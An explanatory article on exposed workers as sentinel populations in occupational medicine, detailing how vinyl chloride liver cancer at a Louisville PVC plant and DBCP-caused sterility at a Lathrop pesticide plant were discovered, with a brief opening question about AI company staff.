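# Exposed workers as sentinel populations in occupational medicine, and whether AI company staff could be one

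## What is a sentinel population, and why are some hazards seen in workers first?

A sentinel population is a group that is exposed to a hazard earlier than other people, or in larger doses, so that its illnesses serve as a warning to everyone else. Workers can be such a group. Since the eighteenth century, physicians in occupational medicine, the branch of medicine concerned with illness and injury from work, have found hazards that also reach people outside the workplace, usually in smaller amounts. For example, physicians learned what soot, asbestos and benzene do to the body largely from the people who swept, mined or manufactured them.

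The idea may also apply to staff at companies that develop AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction). These companies often have staff use the agents before the public can. Whether those staff could be a sentinel population depends on what made earlier workforces informative, and nearly all the evidence on that comes from workers exposed to chemicals, dusts or radiation.

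### Event, population and reporter

A sentinel health event is an illness, disability or early death that should have been prevented. Philip Landrigan, a physician who once ran the surveillance division of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), explained the term in a 1997 editorial note to a reprint of CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974). His examples from general medicine are maternal deaths in childbirth, cholera outbreaks and even a single case of polio, since a working vaccination programme should prevent every case.

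The occupational version, abbreviated SHE(O), also requires that the illness come from work. According to *Surveillance for the Effects of Workplace Exposure* (Halperin and Frazier, 1985), such an event may prompt a study of the workplace or warn that it needs safer materials, engineering controls, protective equipment or medical care. By then, NIOSH staff had helped draw up a list of diseases to treat as SHE(O)s.

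A sentinel event is a case of illness. The sentinel population is the group in which cases would appear first, though most of its members may be well. A sentinel reporter is the clinician or clinic that sees the cases and reports them. In eighteenth-century London, scrotal cancer in a young chimney sweep was the event, the sweeps were the population, and the surgeon Percivall Pott was the reporter.

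A heavily exposed group can provide a warning only if someone recognizes and reports that its illnesses may come from work. In 1700 Bernardino Ramazzini, the Italian founder of occupational medicine, urged physicians to ask every patient what work they did, according to the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia. Nearly three centuries later, Halperin and Frazier found that physicians still often failed to consider occupational causes, and suspected that poor training was the reason. Asking about work matters because, as Landrigan explains in a note for the CDC, most work-related illness looks the same in the clinic as illness from other causes, so physicians can distinguish them only by the patient's history.

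### Why illness appears in workers first

According to Landrigan's CDC note, workers have the heaviest exposure to chemical toxins and physical agents of any part of the US population, and that exposure is intense and prolonged. They therefore develop toxic illness more often than the public, sooner after a new compound is introduced, and in more severe forms. More frequent illness gives a physician more cases to connect. Earlier illness can appear when fewer people outside the industry have been exposed to the compound. Severe illness is easier to notice because a worker with a failing liver goes to a doctor, whereas one with slightly abnormal blood chemistry may never know.

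Landrigan offers this as a general rule, without comparing rates of illness in workers and the public, but his examples cover a wide range of organs and trades: bladder cancer in dye workers, leukaemia in chemical workers who handle benzene, and kidney failure in lead workers.

Dose is only part of the explanation, because investigators also need to be able to count the people exposed. Loomis, Guha and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying occupational carcinogens*, stress that workplaces contain well-defined populations whose exposure can be measured. An employer usually knows who worked in which department and when, but there is no comparable record of everyone who has breathed a little of the same vapour in a kitchen or a street. Jochems, Vilahur and colleagues (2026), in *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition*, add that workers' exposure sometimes lasts a whole working life.

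These advantages have shrunk in richer countries. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, investigators found most of the well-known occupational causes of cancer when doses were high, exposed workforces were large and each job involved few substances. A job title then indicated fairly well what a worker was exposed to, such as benzene for shoe workers or asbestos for shipyard workers. Western workers now tend to have lower exposures to more substances at once, in smaller groups. Jochems and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of workers are exposed to more than one carcinogen during their working lives, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the harm.

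Findings from workers also do not apply directly to other people. Studies of heavily exposed workers can establish that a substance causes a disease, but investigators must separately estimate how much disease it causes at the lower doses the public receives.

### When the link is easy to see

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, looked at how such discoveries happen in a 1985 study of workplace illness. Its chapter *Health Hazard Identification* names two factors that make a workplace hazard easier to identify: conditions at work differ greatly from those of daily life, and the workers develop a distinctive or very rare disease. Match workers who handled phosphorus developed "phossy jaw", which destroyed the jawbone, and adults who worked with lead developed "wrist drop", a paralysis of the hand. In both cases the exposure and the disease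 were unusual, so there were few other possible explanations.

Asbestos shows how much the second condition matters, because it causes both a rare cancer and a common one. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, hardly ever occurs in people without asbestos exposure. *Health Hazard Identification* records that cases in asbestos workers immediately raised the question of an occupational cause, and that an answer followed fairly quickly. The link to lung cancer took much longer to gain acceptance. Individual case reports linking asbestos to cancer began to appear in the 1930s, but acceptance came only after a 1955 study by the epidemiologist Richard Doll. Smoking causes most lung cancer, so a single case in an asbestos worker was weak evidence that asbestos was responsible. Researchers could detect the excess only by comparing rates between groups, and even then they could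 not tell whether asbestos had caused a particular smoker's tumour.

The early cases in the table below mostly meet one or both conditions.

| Workers and disease | Date | Observer | What made the link visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney sweeps, cancer of the scrotum | 1775 | Percivall Pott, London surgeon | Young, otherwise healthy men had a cancer that he associated with old age, always in the same place, where soot lodged in the skin |
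| Copper and tin smelters in Cornwall, cancer of the scrotum | 1822 | Ayrton-Paris | The cancer was frequent in one trade, and he suspected its arsenic fumes |
| Miners at Schneeberg in Saxony, lung cancer | 1879 | Härting and Hesse | Lung cancer was unusually common among the miners of one district |
| Dye workers, bladder cancer | 1895 | Ludwig Rehn, Frankfurt surgeon | Several bladder tumours appeared in a small group of men who made the dye fuchsin |
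| Radium dial painters, destruction of the jaw and later bone cancer | 1925 | Harrison Martland, New Jersey pathologist | A rare jaw disease struck young women who shaped their radium-coated brushes with their lips |

Pott relied on the age of the patients, the site of the tumour and a plausible cause, without giving figures, and the ILO Encyclopaedia still calls his account a model of lucidity. Cancers in a single trade can still reveal a hazard today. Jochems and colleagues describe how the solvent 1,2-dichloropropane joined the list of established human carcinogens after Japanese researchers found a strong association between bile duct cancer and work in printing. Bile duct cancer is uncommon enough for a cluster in one trade to stand out.

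Recognizing a hazard early did not always lead to prompt action. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that lung cancer at Schneeberg remained a serious public health problem more than a century after 1879. Byssinosis, a lung disease of cotton workers that begins with a tight chest and is worst on Monday mornings, had been known in some form for hundreds of years, but American authorities ignored it as an occupational disease until shortly before the *Health Hazard Identification* chapter appeared. The chapter gives an estimate of 84,000 active workers with the acute form in 1979.

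### The terms of measurement

When a disease is common, a striking case history is not enough to link it to a workplace exposure, so investigators have to count cases. Modern occupational epidemiology, the study of how workplace exposures affect the frequency of disease, took shape in the early 1950s. One of its founding works, Case and Hosker's 1954 study of bladder cancer in dye workers, appeared nearly sixty years after Rehn's report. Six terms recur in such studies.

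Exposure is contact with a possible cause of harm, described by its intensity and its duration. A shoemaker who breathes benzene from glue for eight hours a day has a heavier exposure than a customer who visits the shop. Investigators' conclusions can only be as specific as their exposure records. If they know only that people worked as painters, they can establish that painting carries a cancer risk, but not which ingredient is responsible.

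Latency is the time from first exposure until harm appears. The four men in the CDC report had each worked with polyvinyl chloride for at least 14 years before they fell ill with a rare liver cancer. So if workers are healthy five years after a chemical is introduced, that is weak evidence that the chemical is safe.

The background rate is how often an outcome occurs in people without the exposure. The CDC put the US total for that liver cancer, angiosarcoma, in 1974 at about 25 cases a year, so a few cases at one factory were startling. The same number of lung cancers would not have stood out, because lung cancer is much more common.

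Person-years are the number of people observed multiplied by the years each was observed. Two hundred workers followed for ten years contribute 2,000 person-years. Multiplying person-years by the background rate gives the number of cases expected if the work does no harm. At a background rate of one case per 1,000 people a year, that would be two cases. Two thousand workers followed for one year also contribute 2,000 person-years, but if they are all new to the job, following them for that year can't show whether the work causes a disease with a latency of 14 years.

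Medical screening tests people without symptoms for early signs of disease. Halperin and Frazier give the example of laboratory tests that look for cell changes suggesting bladder cancer in workers exposed to MBOCA, a chemical that causes the disease in animals. Outside the workplace, physicians normally screen only for conditions they can treat. In occupational medicine, an untreatable disease can also be worth finding, because one worker's diagnosis may lead the employer to reduce exposure for the others.

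Surveillance means collecting and comparing data across a group in order to act on them. Filing each cell test in the worker's own folder is only screening. It becomes surveillance when someone pools the results, sees that the abnormal ones come from one production line, and has the line enclosed.

Screening can easily take place without surveillance. In 1985 Halperin and Frazier called it "startling" that US federal workplace regulations required employers to generate screening data for several hazards but never required surveillance of the results. Screening was also not closely matched to hazards. In a national survey of 1972–74, 28% of workers exposed to dust had received chest X-rays, compared with 25% of industrial workers overall.

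### How many carcinogens came to light in workers

The contribution of workers is easiest to count in cancer research. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to review the evidence on suspected carcinogens. It publishes their evaluations as monographs and places agents it judges carcinogenic to humans in Group 1.

Loomis and colleagues reviewed all 120 agents in Group 1 as of October 2017. For 59 of them, sufficient evidence in humans came at least partly from studies of exposed workers. Twelve of the 59 were occupations, industries or processes, such as aluminium production, evaluated without a single named agent. The other 47, or 39% of Group 1, were specific substances, mixtures and types of radiation.

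This is the newest full count. It includes any agent for which worker studies helped to prove that it causes cancer, regardless of who first suspected it. For eight of the 47, including sunlight and second-hand tobacco smoke, evidence from outside the workplace also contributed to the first Group 1 classification. Loomis and colleagues judge that, apart from tobacco smoking, most of the carcinogens recognised between the nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth were discovered through observations of workers, like those Pott made, but they give no count.

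The list of occupational carcinogens has grown from 16 agents in Doll and Peto's 1981 review to 28 in Siemiatycki and colleagues' *Listing Occupational Carcinogens* (2004) and 47 in 2017. Part of the increase comes from a change in counting, since the 2004 list treated all ionising radiation as one entry and the 2017 list separates its types. Agents can also be classified long after their hazards are discovered. A poster by IARC (2019) assigns 11 of the 47 to 1971–1980, when the monographs began, and one of those 11 is soot, which Pott had written about two centuries earlier.

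Group 1 has expanded since the count. *Worker-Informed Science and the IARC Monographs* (DeBono, 2022) reports that it held 122 agents in June 2022. IARC evaluated work as a firefighter that same month, and it is now in Group 1, but under the 2017 rules it would be counted as an occupation. A stronger candidate for a forty-eighth agent is acrylonitrile, used to make plastics and synthetic fibres. AIHA (2025), the American industrial hygiene association, reported that IARC had moved it from "possibly carcinogenic" to Group 1 on evidence that it causes lung cancer. Jochems and colleagues list the same decision as a reaffirmation, which is inconsistent with IARC's earlier, lower rating.

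These figures cover only carcinogens that were identified, so they cannot show how often workers were exposed to one and nobody noticed. IARC has evaluated roughly 1,000 agents and found the evidence on human cancer inadequate for most of them, often because the relevant studies were too small or did not exist. Loomis and colleagues add that only a small fraction of the more than 80,000 chemicals registered for use in the United States have been evaluated for carcinogenicity.

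## How did four liver cancers at one factory expose vinyl chloride?

Vinyl chloride is a colourless gas. According to IARC, more than 95% of it goes into making polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic used mainly for pipes. In January 1974 the B.F. Goodrich company told the US government that men who made PVC at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the cells that line the liver's blood vessels. Within a year, federal regulators had cut the workplace limit for vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

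### Work in the reactors

PVC is made by polymerization, a reaction that joins vinyl chloride molecules into long chains. At Louisville, pipes carried vinyl chloride into large reactor vats, where workers added catalysts and other chemicals. After the reaction, they emptied the vats into other tanks, recovered the leftover gas, and dried and packed the plastic. In *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant* (1974), Falk, Creech and colleagues reported that the system was closed for most of this process. They judged that workers were most heavily exposed afterwards, when they opened and cleaned the reactors.

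Some PVC always stuck to the reactor walls. Until the late 1960s a man went inside and chipped it off by hand, which released vinyl chloride trapped in the crust. *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Following Vinyl Chloride Exposure* (Block, 1974) describes tanks about 10 feet high with a single 2-foot opening at the top. Nearly every employee had done this work for a time, because new men usually started as "chemical helpers", whose main job was cleaning reactors.

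Vinyl chloride is a narcotic gas, and it sometimes knocked cleaners unconscious. Bernard Skaggs, who joined the plant in 1955, recalled his supervisors saying that the gas was a problem only at doses high enough to knock someone out. The Pittsburgh Union Progress, a newspaper produced by striking journalists, retold his story in 2025.

By Goodrich's own figures, the plant complied with the law. *Cancer Deaths Among PVC Workers Cause Concern*, a report in the trade magazine C&EN on 28 January 1974, gives those figures as maximum exposures of 50 to 100 ppm, possibly higher for short periods. The federal limit was 500 ppm averaged over time, so it allowed brief exposures at much higher levels. *Angiosarcoma of the Liver* (Anthony, Bancel and Dallimore, 2019), a European vinyl industry guide for pathologists, gives a range of 250 to 10,000 ppm for manual cleaning.

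### The four men

The report that CDC published on 9 February 1974 described four men from the plant's polymerization section, which employed about 270 people.

| Man | Age when illness began | Years of work with PVC before illness | First signs | Diagnosis of angiosarcoma | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 17 | Lump in the upper abdomen, August 1967 | September 1967, by biopsy | January 1968 |
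| 2 | 36 | 14 | Bleeding from the gut, January 1970 | May 1970, by biopsy | September 1971 |
| 3 | 41 | 14 | Bleeding from the gut, January 1964 | March 1973, at autopsy | March 1973 |
| 4 | 58 | 27 | Enlarged liver and spleen, weight loss and jaundice, July 1973 | December 1973, at autopsy | December 1973 |

Doctors had diagnosed the third and fourth men with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The third man lived with that diagnosis for more than seven years. Falk and colleagues record that one of his several biopsies indicated toxic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by a chemical. The fourth man had two biopsies in the months before he died, and both appeared to show severe cirrhosis.

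These errors were easy to make because all four men had extensive cirrhosis as well as cancer, and a biopsy samples only a small part of the liver. The early symptoms were also misleading, and Block found that doctors had initially diagnosed a stomach ulcer in three of the first six cases. Without autopsies on the third and fourth men, the plant would have had two known angiosarcomas instead of four.

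There were few other explanations for the cancers. None of the four men had a history of prolonged heavy drinking, and none had been exposed to arsenic or thorium dioxide, the two substances already known to cause this cancer in people. Thorium dioxide is a radioactive substance that was once injected as a liquid to make blood vessels visible on X-rays.

### From the plant to the government

John Creech, the plant physician, and Maurice Johnson, Goodrich's corporate medical director, made the connection. According to Landrigan's 1997 note for CDC, they had evaluated three men with angiosarcoma within two years, and they learned by taking careful histories that all three worked in the same department. In January 1974 Creech told his superiors, and the company notified NIOSH.

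The University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* gives a different account, in which surgeons in the city noticed the cluster and approached the plant's managers. Both accounts may be partly right, since local hospitals had treated the men, and Falk and colleagues thank eleven physicians for supplying records and tissue. But Creech was better placed to notice the cluster than any one surgeon, because patients from different hospitals all belonged to the workforce he looked after.

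NIOSH received the notice on 22 January, according to *NIOSH Testimony by J. K. Wagoner, August 21, 1974*, a statement to the US Senate by the institute's director of field studies. The company initially reported three deaths, one in 1971 and two in 1973. Government experts and safety inspectors arrived at the plant within 48 hours. C&EN called the company's notice the first that NIOSH had received voluntarily from a firm about a serious health problem, although NIOSH was then less than three years old.

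On 1 February NIOSH and CDC briefed other federal agencies, including the National Cancer Institute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They then set up working groups on epidemiology, toxicology, industrial hygiene and chemical analysis methods. The epidemiology group's recommendations, dated 4 February, listed four sets of people who might be at risk: those who made vinyl chloride, those who turned it into PVC, those who made goods from PVC, and consumers. The group gave priority to the second set because the four men had belonged to it, but also asked for information on vinyl chloride in aerosol sprays and household products.

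Five days later, CDC published the four cases, which now included the man who died in 1968. The cancer is so rare that four cases in one section of one plant were very unlikely to be a coincidence. But CDC said only that the cluster raised the possibility of a cancer-causing substance in the workplace, "conceivably vinyl chloride itself". The section also handled other chemicals, and nobody had yet looked for the cancer at other plants.

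### Why earlier signs had not settled the matter

Men who cleaned the tanks had already developed acro-osteolysis, an unusual disease in which the bones at the fingertips dissolve, the fingers shorten and circulation in the hands deteriorates. Skaggs's hands began to swell within a year of starting work, and a 1959 X-ray showed that bone was missing from his fingertips. By 1964 Creech had found four such cases at Louisville. In 1967 company researchers described 31 workers with the disease. According to the Pittsburgh Union Progress, Creech later testified that an early draft of their paper named vinyl chloride as the suspected cause and that someone removed the passage.

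Goodrich introduced high-pressure water hoses for cleaning the reactors, mainly to prevent acro-osteolysis, and men then went inside much less often. But damaged finger bones gave physicians no reason to expect cancer. Nor would the bone damage have identified the men who later developed cancer, because none of the 11 men with liver disease in Falk's series had a history of acro-osteolysis. *Vinyl chloride-associated liver disease* (Berk, Martin and colleagues, 1976) connects the two diseases through the workforce, since the population in which physicians found bone loss in the mid-1960s was the one they found to be at risk of liver cancer in 1974.

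A Soviet study in 1949 also linked work with vinyl chloride to liver problems. In 1961 the manufacturer Dow published animal experiments in which 100 ppm harmed the liver, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. Dow adopted that limit for its own plants, but the federal limit was still 500 ppm in 1974. At a hearing in February 1974, Irving Selikoff, a specialist in occupational disease at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, said that evidence of potentially serious disease in these workers went back 25 years. Medical World News (1974) reported that he criticized scientists and regulators for not responding adequately.

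The first published evidence that vinyl chloride could cause cancer came in 1971, when the Italian researcher Viola and his colleagues reported tumours of the skin, lungs and bones in rats that had inhaled it. The rats breathed 30,000 ppm, sixty times the legal limit for workers, and the reported tumours did not include the liver cancer later found at Louisville. A regulator could reasonably doubt that the result applied to people who breathed far less.

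Another Italian scientist, Cesare Maltoni, answered that doubt at the February hearing held by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace limits. He reported that rats had developed angiosarcoma of the liver at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. Manufacturers already knew of his findings, which they had agreed in 1972 to keep secret. The animal results and the Louisville cases were much stronger evidence together, because the same rare tumour had appeared in the same organ in both species. An industry-funded study soon found the tumour in mice at 50 ppm.

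### Screening the Louisville workforce

Goodrich then examined all 1,183 current employees at the plant for signs of liver disease, including people who had never worked in polymerization, so that investigators could compare them with those who had. Employees first had blood tests of liver function. Those with abnormal results had further tests, which could include a liver scan and, if suspicion remained, a surgical biopsy. Surgeons preferred an open operation to a needle because these tumours are full of blood vessels and can bleed fatally.

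One man had vague pain on the right side of his abdomen, and the company laboratory found a raised level of one enzyme in his blood. His chest X-ray was normal and his liver scan was inconclusive. His doctors decided to operate because of his work history, and they found a large liver with widespread tumour. Before January 1974, the same test results might not have led to surgery.

The programme found two more men with angiosarcoma, both in February 1974, and three with portal fibrosis (scarring around the veins that carry blood into the liver). One of the two men with cancer had no symptoms. Both were PVC workers, and at the time of Falk's report, biopsies had confirmed no angiosarcoma or non-alcoholic liver disease in other employees.

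Screening offered little to the men with cancer. Surgeons could not remove the tumour in at least one of the two, and most patients with this cancer die within a few months of diagnosis. The blood tests were also an unreliable warning, since several men with advanced disease had only slightly abnormal results. Finding fibrosis was potentially more useful, because Falk and colleagues thought it might be an early stage of the cancer, and that the damage might stop or even reverse if a worker moved away from the gas.

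Some support for that idea came from Germany, where physicians at the University of Bonn had seen an unusual form of scarring in the livers of about 50 vinyl chloride workers. Hans Popper, a liver specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, compared their slides with a biopsy taken from one of the Louisville men before his tumour developed. Medical World News reports that he and a colleague saw similarities, though Popper said the progression from scarring to cancer was not yet proved.

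### The eleven cases

Falk and colleagues combined the two cancers found by screening with cases from the plant's records. They searched employees' death records and found the four angiosarcomas that CDC had described and a fifth in a man who died in April 1964. His doctors had first suspected a diseased gallbladder, but the autopsy correctly identified his cancer. This first recorded warning came nearly ten years before Goodrich contacted NIOSH, but a single case had not led anyone to look for others. The researchers also used medical histories to identify four men with non-malignant liver disease, diagnosed between 1968 and 1973.

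The employment records of these 11 men helped show where the hazard was. Together the sick men had worked at the plant for about 208 years, 187 of them (nine-tenths) in the four polymerization buildings. Those buildings employed only 160 people in 1973, roughly one-seventh of the workforce, while the rest of the plant employed about 950.

All four buildings used vinyl chloride, but they made different products. Two made only pure PVC resin, while the others also made PVC paste, latex or plastics that combined vinyl chloride with other ingredients. The sick men's work histories included all four buildings, so a chemical or procedure found in only one was unlikely to be the cause.

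It was less clear what kind of exposure mattered. Block considered whether the cause was many years of low exposure or high exposure long before the illness. The men's long employment seemed to favour the first explanation, but all six men in his report had once cleaned reactors, so the second was also possible. Falk and colleagues found that six men who had spent at least 20 months as chemical helpers fell ill after an average of 15.1 years at the plant, compared with 23.5 years for five men who had spent nine months or less in the job. This suggests that heavier exposure brought on the disease sooner, although a comparison of 11 men is weak evidence.

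A clearer example is a man outside Falk's series who worked at the Louisville plant for a few years in the early 1950s and had no other known contact with vinyl chloride. He died of angiosarcoma in 1969, aged 41, about 18 years after he was first exposed. Screening current employees would have missed him, and he was not among the five deaths from the plant's records. The NIOSH and CDC surveillance network, which collected suspected cases from elsewhere, identified him. Wagoner took his case to mean that the process leading to cancer could continue after exposure ended.

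### Evidence from other plants

By August 1974 the surveillance network had found 21 angiosarcomas in polymerization workers, 14 in the United States and the others in Europe. Heath, Falk and Creech described 13 documented American cases at four plants in *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers* (1975), and calculated that this was at least 400 times the number expected in a workforce of that size. After this, a fault peculiar to the Louisville plant could no longer plausibly explain the cancers.

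NIOSH also compared deaths among 930 white men at two polymerization plants with death rates for white men in the general population. To allow for latency, it included only men with at least five years of employment whose first job in the relevant departments had begun at least ten years earlier. Between 1950 and 1973 the results were:

| Cause of death | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 109 | 105.4 |
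| All cancers | 31 | 19.7 |
| Liver cancer | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cancer of the brain and nervous system | 4 | 0.7 |

The total number of deaths was close to normal, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the excess of cancer. An industry-sponsored study had found fewer deaths than expected. Wagoner attributed this to the study's large share of recently hired workers, who had not had time to develop the disease.

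NIOSH's figures probably understated the danger, because researchers could not trace 285 of the 930 men, almost a third, and counted all of them as alive. The apparent excess of brain cancer was less certain than that of liver cancer, because it rested on only four deaths.

### The dispute over the 1 ppm limit

Kentucky acted first, setting a state limit of 200 ppm. OSHA then proposed cutting the federal limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm. Manufacturers said that they could not meet that limit and that it would drive PVC production overseas. An industry-sponsored study estimated that compliance would cost more than $25 billion.

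OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit despite these objections, and manufacturers challenged it in court and lost. Before the year ended, a large producer announced a new closed process that greatly reduced leaks of vinyl chloride and kept nearly all of it away from workers. The company patented the process and made substantial profits by licensing it to competitors, according to Landrigan's note for CDC, and the industry continued to grow.

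This outcome contradicts the claim that 1 ppm was impossible. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Landrigan gives no figure for what the industry eventually spent. Sealed equipment also suited this hazard because it could protect workers without replacing the product, and manufacturers wanted to keep vinyl chloride, a raw material, from escaping.

In 1997 Landrigan wrote that new cases in polymerization workers had been "virtually eliminated". This was encouraging but somewhat early, because only 23 years had passed since the 1974 change and the first American cases had taken an average of 20.3 years to appear. Anthony and colleagues later gave a typical latency of 25 years or more. The early average may have been too short because American production had begun only about 35 years before 1974, so cases with longer latencies had not yet had time to appear.

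### Did the warning protect the public?

Consumers were inhaling vinyl chloride too, because manufacturers used it as a propellant in hairsprays and pesticide sprays. Hairdressers could spend much of the day among the fumes. Selikoff said in 1974 that workers "give us hints of what we might find in the population at large".

The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, called for a recall of these sprays. Medical World News reported in May 1974 that the FDA and EPA had asked manufacturers to withdraw them voluntarily. Some vinyl chloride producers had already begun quietly leaving the hairspray business because they feared lawsuits. The Consumer Product Safety Commission later banned vinyl chloride as a propellant. The Louisville cases helped end an exposure that reached people who had never been inside a PVC plant.

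The number of cancers this prevented is unknown, but investigators found cases among people who had handled the sprays at work. An early case was a West German man who had filled pesticide cans with vinyl chloride propellant. The Pittsburgh Union Progress recounts two others that researchers described in 2009. One was a hairdresser who first used such sprays in 1966 and died of angiosarcoma in 2004. Researchers estimated her peak exposures at 129 to 1,234 ppm, which overlaps with the levels in PVC reactors. The other was a barber who had used the sprays for about four years in the early 1970s. Their cancers appeared 38 and 33 years after first exposure, so a physician would have had to ask about products that had disappeared from shops decades earlier.

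There is less evidence of harm from the lower exposures found outside the workplace. In 1974 NIOSH knew of two people with angiosarcoma who had lived close to factories using vinyl chloride or PVC, but living nearby does not establish that the gas caused their cancers. StatPearls, an online medical reference, reports no angiosarcomas linked to the low levels found in groundwater near waste sites. This does not prove that those levels are safe, because a small increase in a rare cancer would be hard to detect.

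The EPA says official concern about vinyl chloride in the 1970s prompted the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which gave the agency powers over chemicals in general. Wagoner had argued in his Senate testimony that the episode showed the need to test substances on animals in advance, as well as to study workers.

### Known cases and regulation in 2026

StatPearls reports 197 angiosarcomas worldwide in workers exposed to vinyl chloride between 1974 and 2000. The European vinyl industry keeps an international register of cases but acknowledges that it is incomplete. In the 1980s, forecasters expected 200 to 1,200 cases in Western Europe and 300 to 400 in the United States over the next 30 years. Anthony and colleagues say these forecasts proved too high but caution that the situation elsewhere may be different. A later edition of StatPearls describes more recent cases in developing economies,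 which suggest that some workers were still heavily exposed long after 1974.

The US workplace limit of 1 ppm has lasted for half a century. In July 2025, OSHA proposed changes to the standard's wording that, according to its notice *Vinyl Chloride* (2025), would remove duplicate language. *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, says one proposed deletion is a respirator training requirement that OSHA says its general respirator rule already covers.

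EPA is reviewing vinyl chloride more broadly. In December 2024 it made the chemical a high priority for risk evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The law requires the agency to finish the evaluation within three to three and a half years of that decision (EPA, 2025), which puts the deadline between December 2027 and mid-2028.

The review is behind schedule. EPA should have published a final scope, which sets out the uses and exposures it will examine, within six months of the designation. In October 2026, EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* still listed only the draft from January 2025. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has given companies until May 2027 to submit health and safety studies under a rule that covers the chemicals it designated alongside vinyl chloride.

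## How did workers discover that a pesticide had made them sterile?

Three years after the plant physician at Louisville noticed a pattern of illness, workers at a pesticide plant in Lathrop, California, noticed one themselves. They handled 1,2-dibromo-3-chloropropane (DBCP), which farmers put into soil to kill nematodes, tiny worms that attack crop roots. Their employer, the Occidental Chemical Company, had mixed and packaged DBCP in its agricultural chemical division since 1962. In the summer of 1977, doctors tested the men in that division who had not had vasectomies and found that more than half had few sperm or none.

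### From lunch-hour talk to sperm counts

Eula Bingham, who then headed OSHA, heard the story that July from a vice-president of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union. Bingham and Monforton's *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* reproduces his account. Over lunch, several men confided to each other that they were worried about not having children. One had a child but had been trying for another for almost two years. Their wives had already seen doctors, so the men began to suspect that the problem was with them.

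*Infertility in Male Pesticide Workers* (Whorton, Krauss and colleagues, 1977) reports that for several years men in the division had been increasingly aware that few of them had recently fathered children. Michael Trout, who worked on the mixing line, told his wife that nobody there was having babies. The couple were trying for a second child at the time. His wife described this to the journalist Cathy Trost, who reported from Lathrop in *Good Neighbor Policy* (1981).

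Infertility has many causes, so a doctor who saw only one of these men would have had little reason to suspect that his job was responsible. Eleven of the 36 men in the division had had vasectomies, so no one could infer anything from the fact that they had stopped having children. Only coworkers who knew which of the men were trying for a baby could see the pattern.

In late June and early July 1977 the union local asked seven men to provide semen samples. The laboratory would release results only to a physician, so the union had them sent to Donald Whorton of the University of California, Berkeley, who had advised it before. All seven results were abnormal.

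Accounts differ on how many men were in this first group. The union's letter to Bingham gives seven, *Reproductive hazards in the workplace* (Landrigan, Melius and colleagues, 1983) gives five, and *Gonadotoxic Effects of DBCP* (Hwang, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2013) gives six. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978) largely resolves the difference. The union tested seven men, and Whorton retested five of them on 22 July. Of the other two, one had had a vasectomy and one did not turn up. A second laboratory found that all five had very few sperm or none.

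### The study of 39 employees

Whorton and his colleagues then examined everyone in the division: 24 production workers, six laboratory workers, four mechanics, three supervisors and two clerks. Three of the 39 were women, all of whom had borne children. Of the 25 men without vasectomies, 14 had low sperm counts or no sperm. Nine of the 14 had no sperm, and two others had counts of at most 1 million per millilitre.

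The researchers compared these 11 men with the 11 whose counts were at least 40 million. The figures below are averages.

| | Counts of 1 million or less | Counts of 40 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm count, million per ml | 0.2 | 93 |
| Years in the division | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| Age | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Follicle-stimulating hormone (FSH), mIU/ml | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Luteinising hormone (LH), mIU/ml | 28.4 | 14.0 |
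| Testosterone, ng/dl | 459 | 463 |

All 11 men with almost no sperm had worked there for at least three years, and none of the 11 men they were compared with had worked there for more than three months. The three men left out of the comparison fitted the same pattern, with counts of 10 to 30 million and between one and three years at the plant. There are about 705,000 ways to pick 11 men out of 22, so chance is not a plausible explanation for why the 11 with almost no sperm were exactly the 11 who had worked there longest. The six-year gap in average age between the groups does not explain it either, since a later study of the whole plant found no link between age and sperm count.

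The researchers used length of service to estimate dose because production workers swapped tasks freely and nobody could work out who had handled more of which chemical.

The normal sperm counts of the newest men could not show that a short exposure was harmless. A sperm cell takes about three months to form and mature (Whorton, in Curry and Lybarger, *NIOSH Conference on Dibromochloropropane*, 1979), so men who had been in the division for a month were still producing sperm that had begun to form before they arrived.

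The men's high levels of the hormone FSH showed that the damage was in the testes. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases FSH, which the testes need to make sperm. Healthy sperm-producing tissue releases a substance that holds FSH down, so FSH rises when that tissue fails. A failing pituitary would have caused low FSH. Biopsies also pointed to testicular damage, since the worst-affected men had lost the cells from which sperm develop.

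LH, the pituitary hormone that prompts the testes to make testosterone, was also high. The researchers could not say why, because testosterone was normal. Normal testosterone explains why the men felt well. None reported a loss of sexual desire or difficulty with erections, and a physical examination would not have revealed the problem.

### How investigators singled out DBCP

The division used about 100 chemicals, so the number of years a man had worked there could not show which one had harmed him. But animal experiments had already linked DBCP to damaged testes, and the plant used far more of it than of two other chemicals that investigators also suspected of affecting reproduction. Its 1976 records add up to about 2.3 million pounds of DBCP, 132,000 pounds of ethylene dibromide, and 24,000 pounds of epichlorohydrin.

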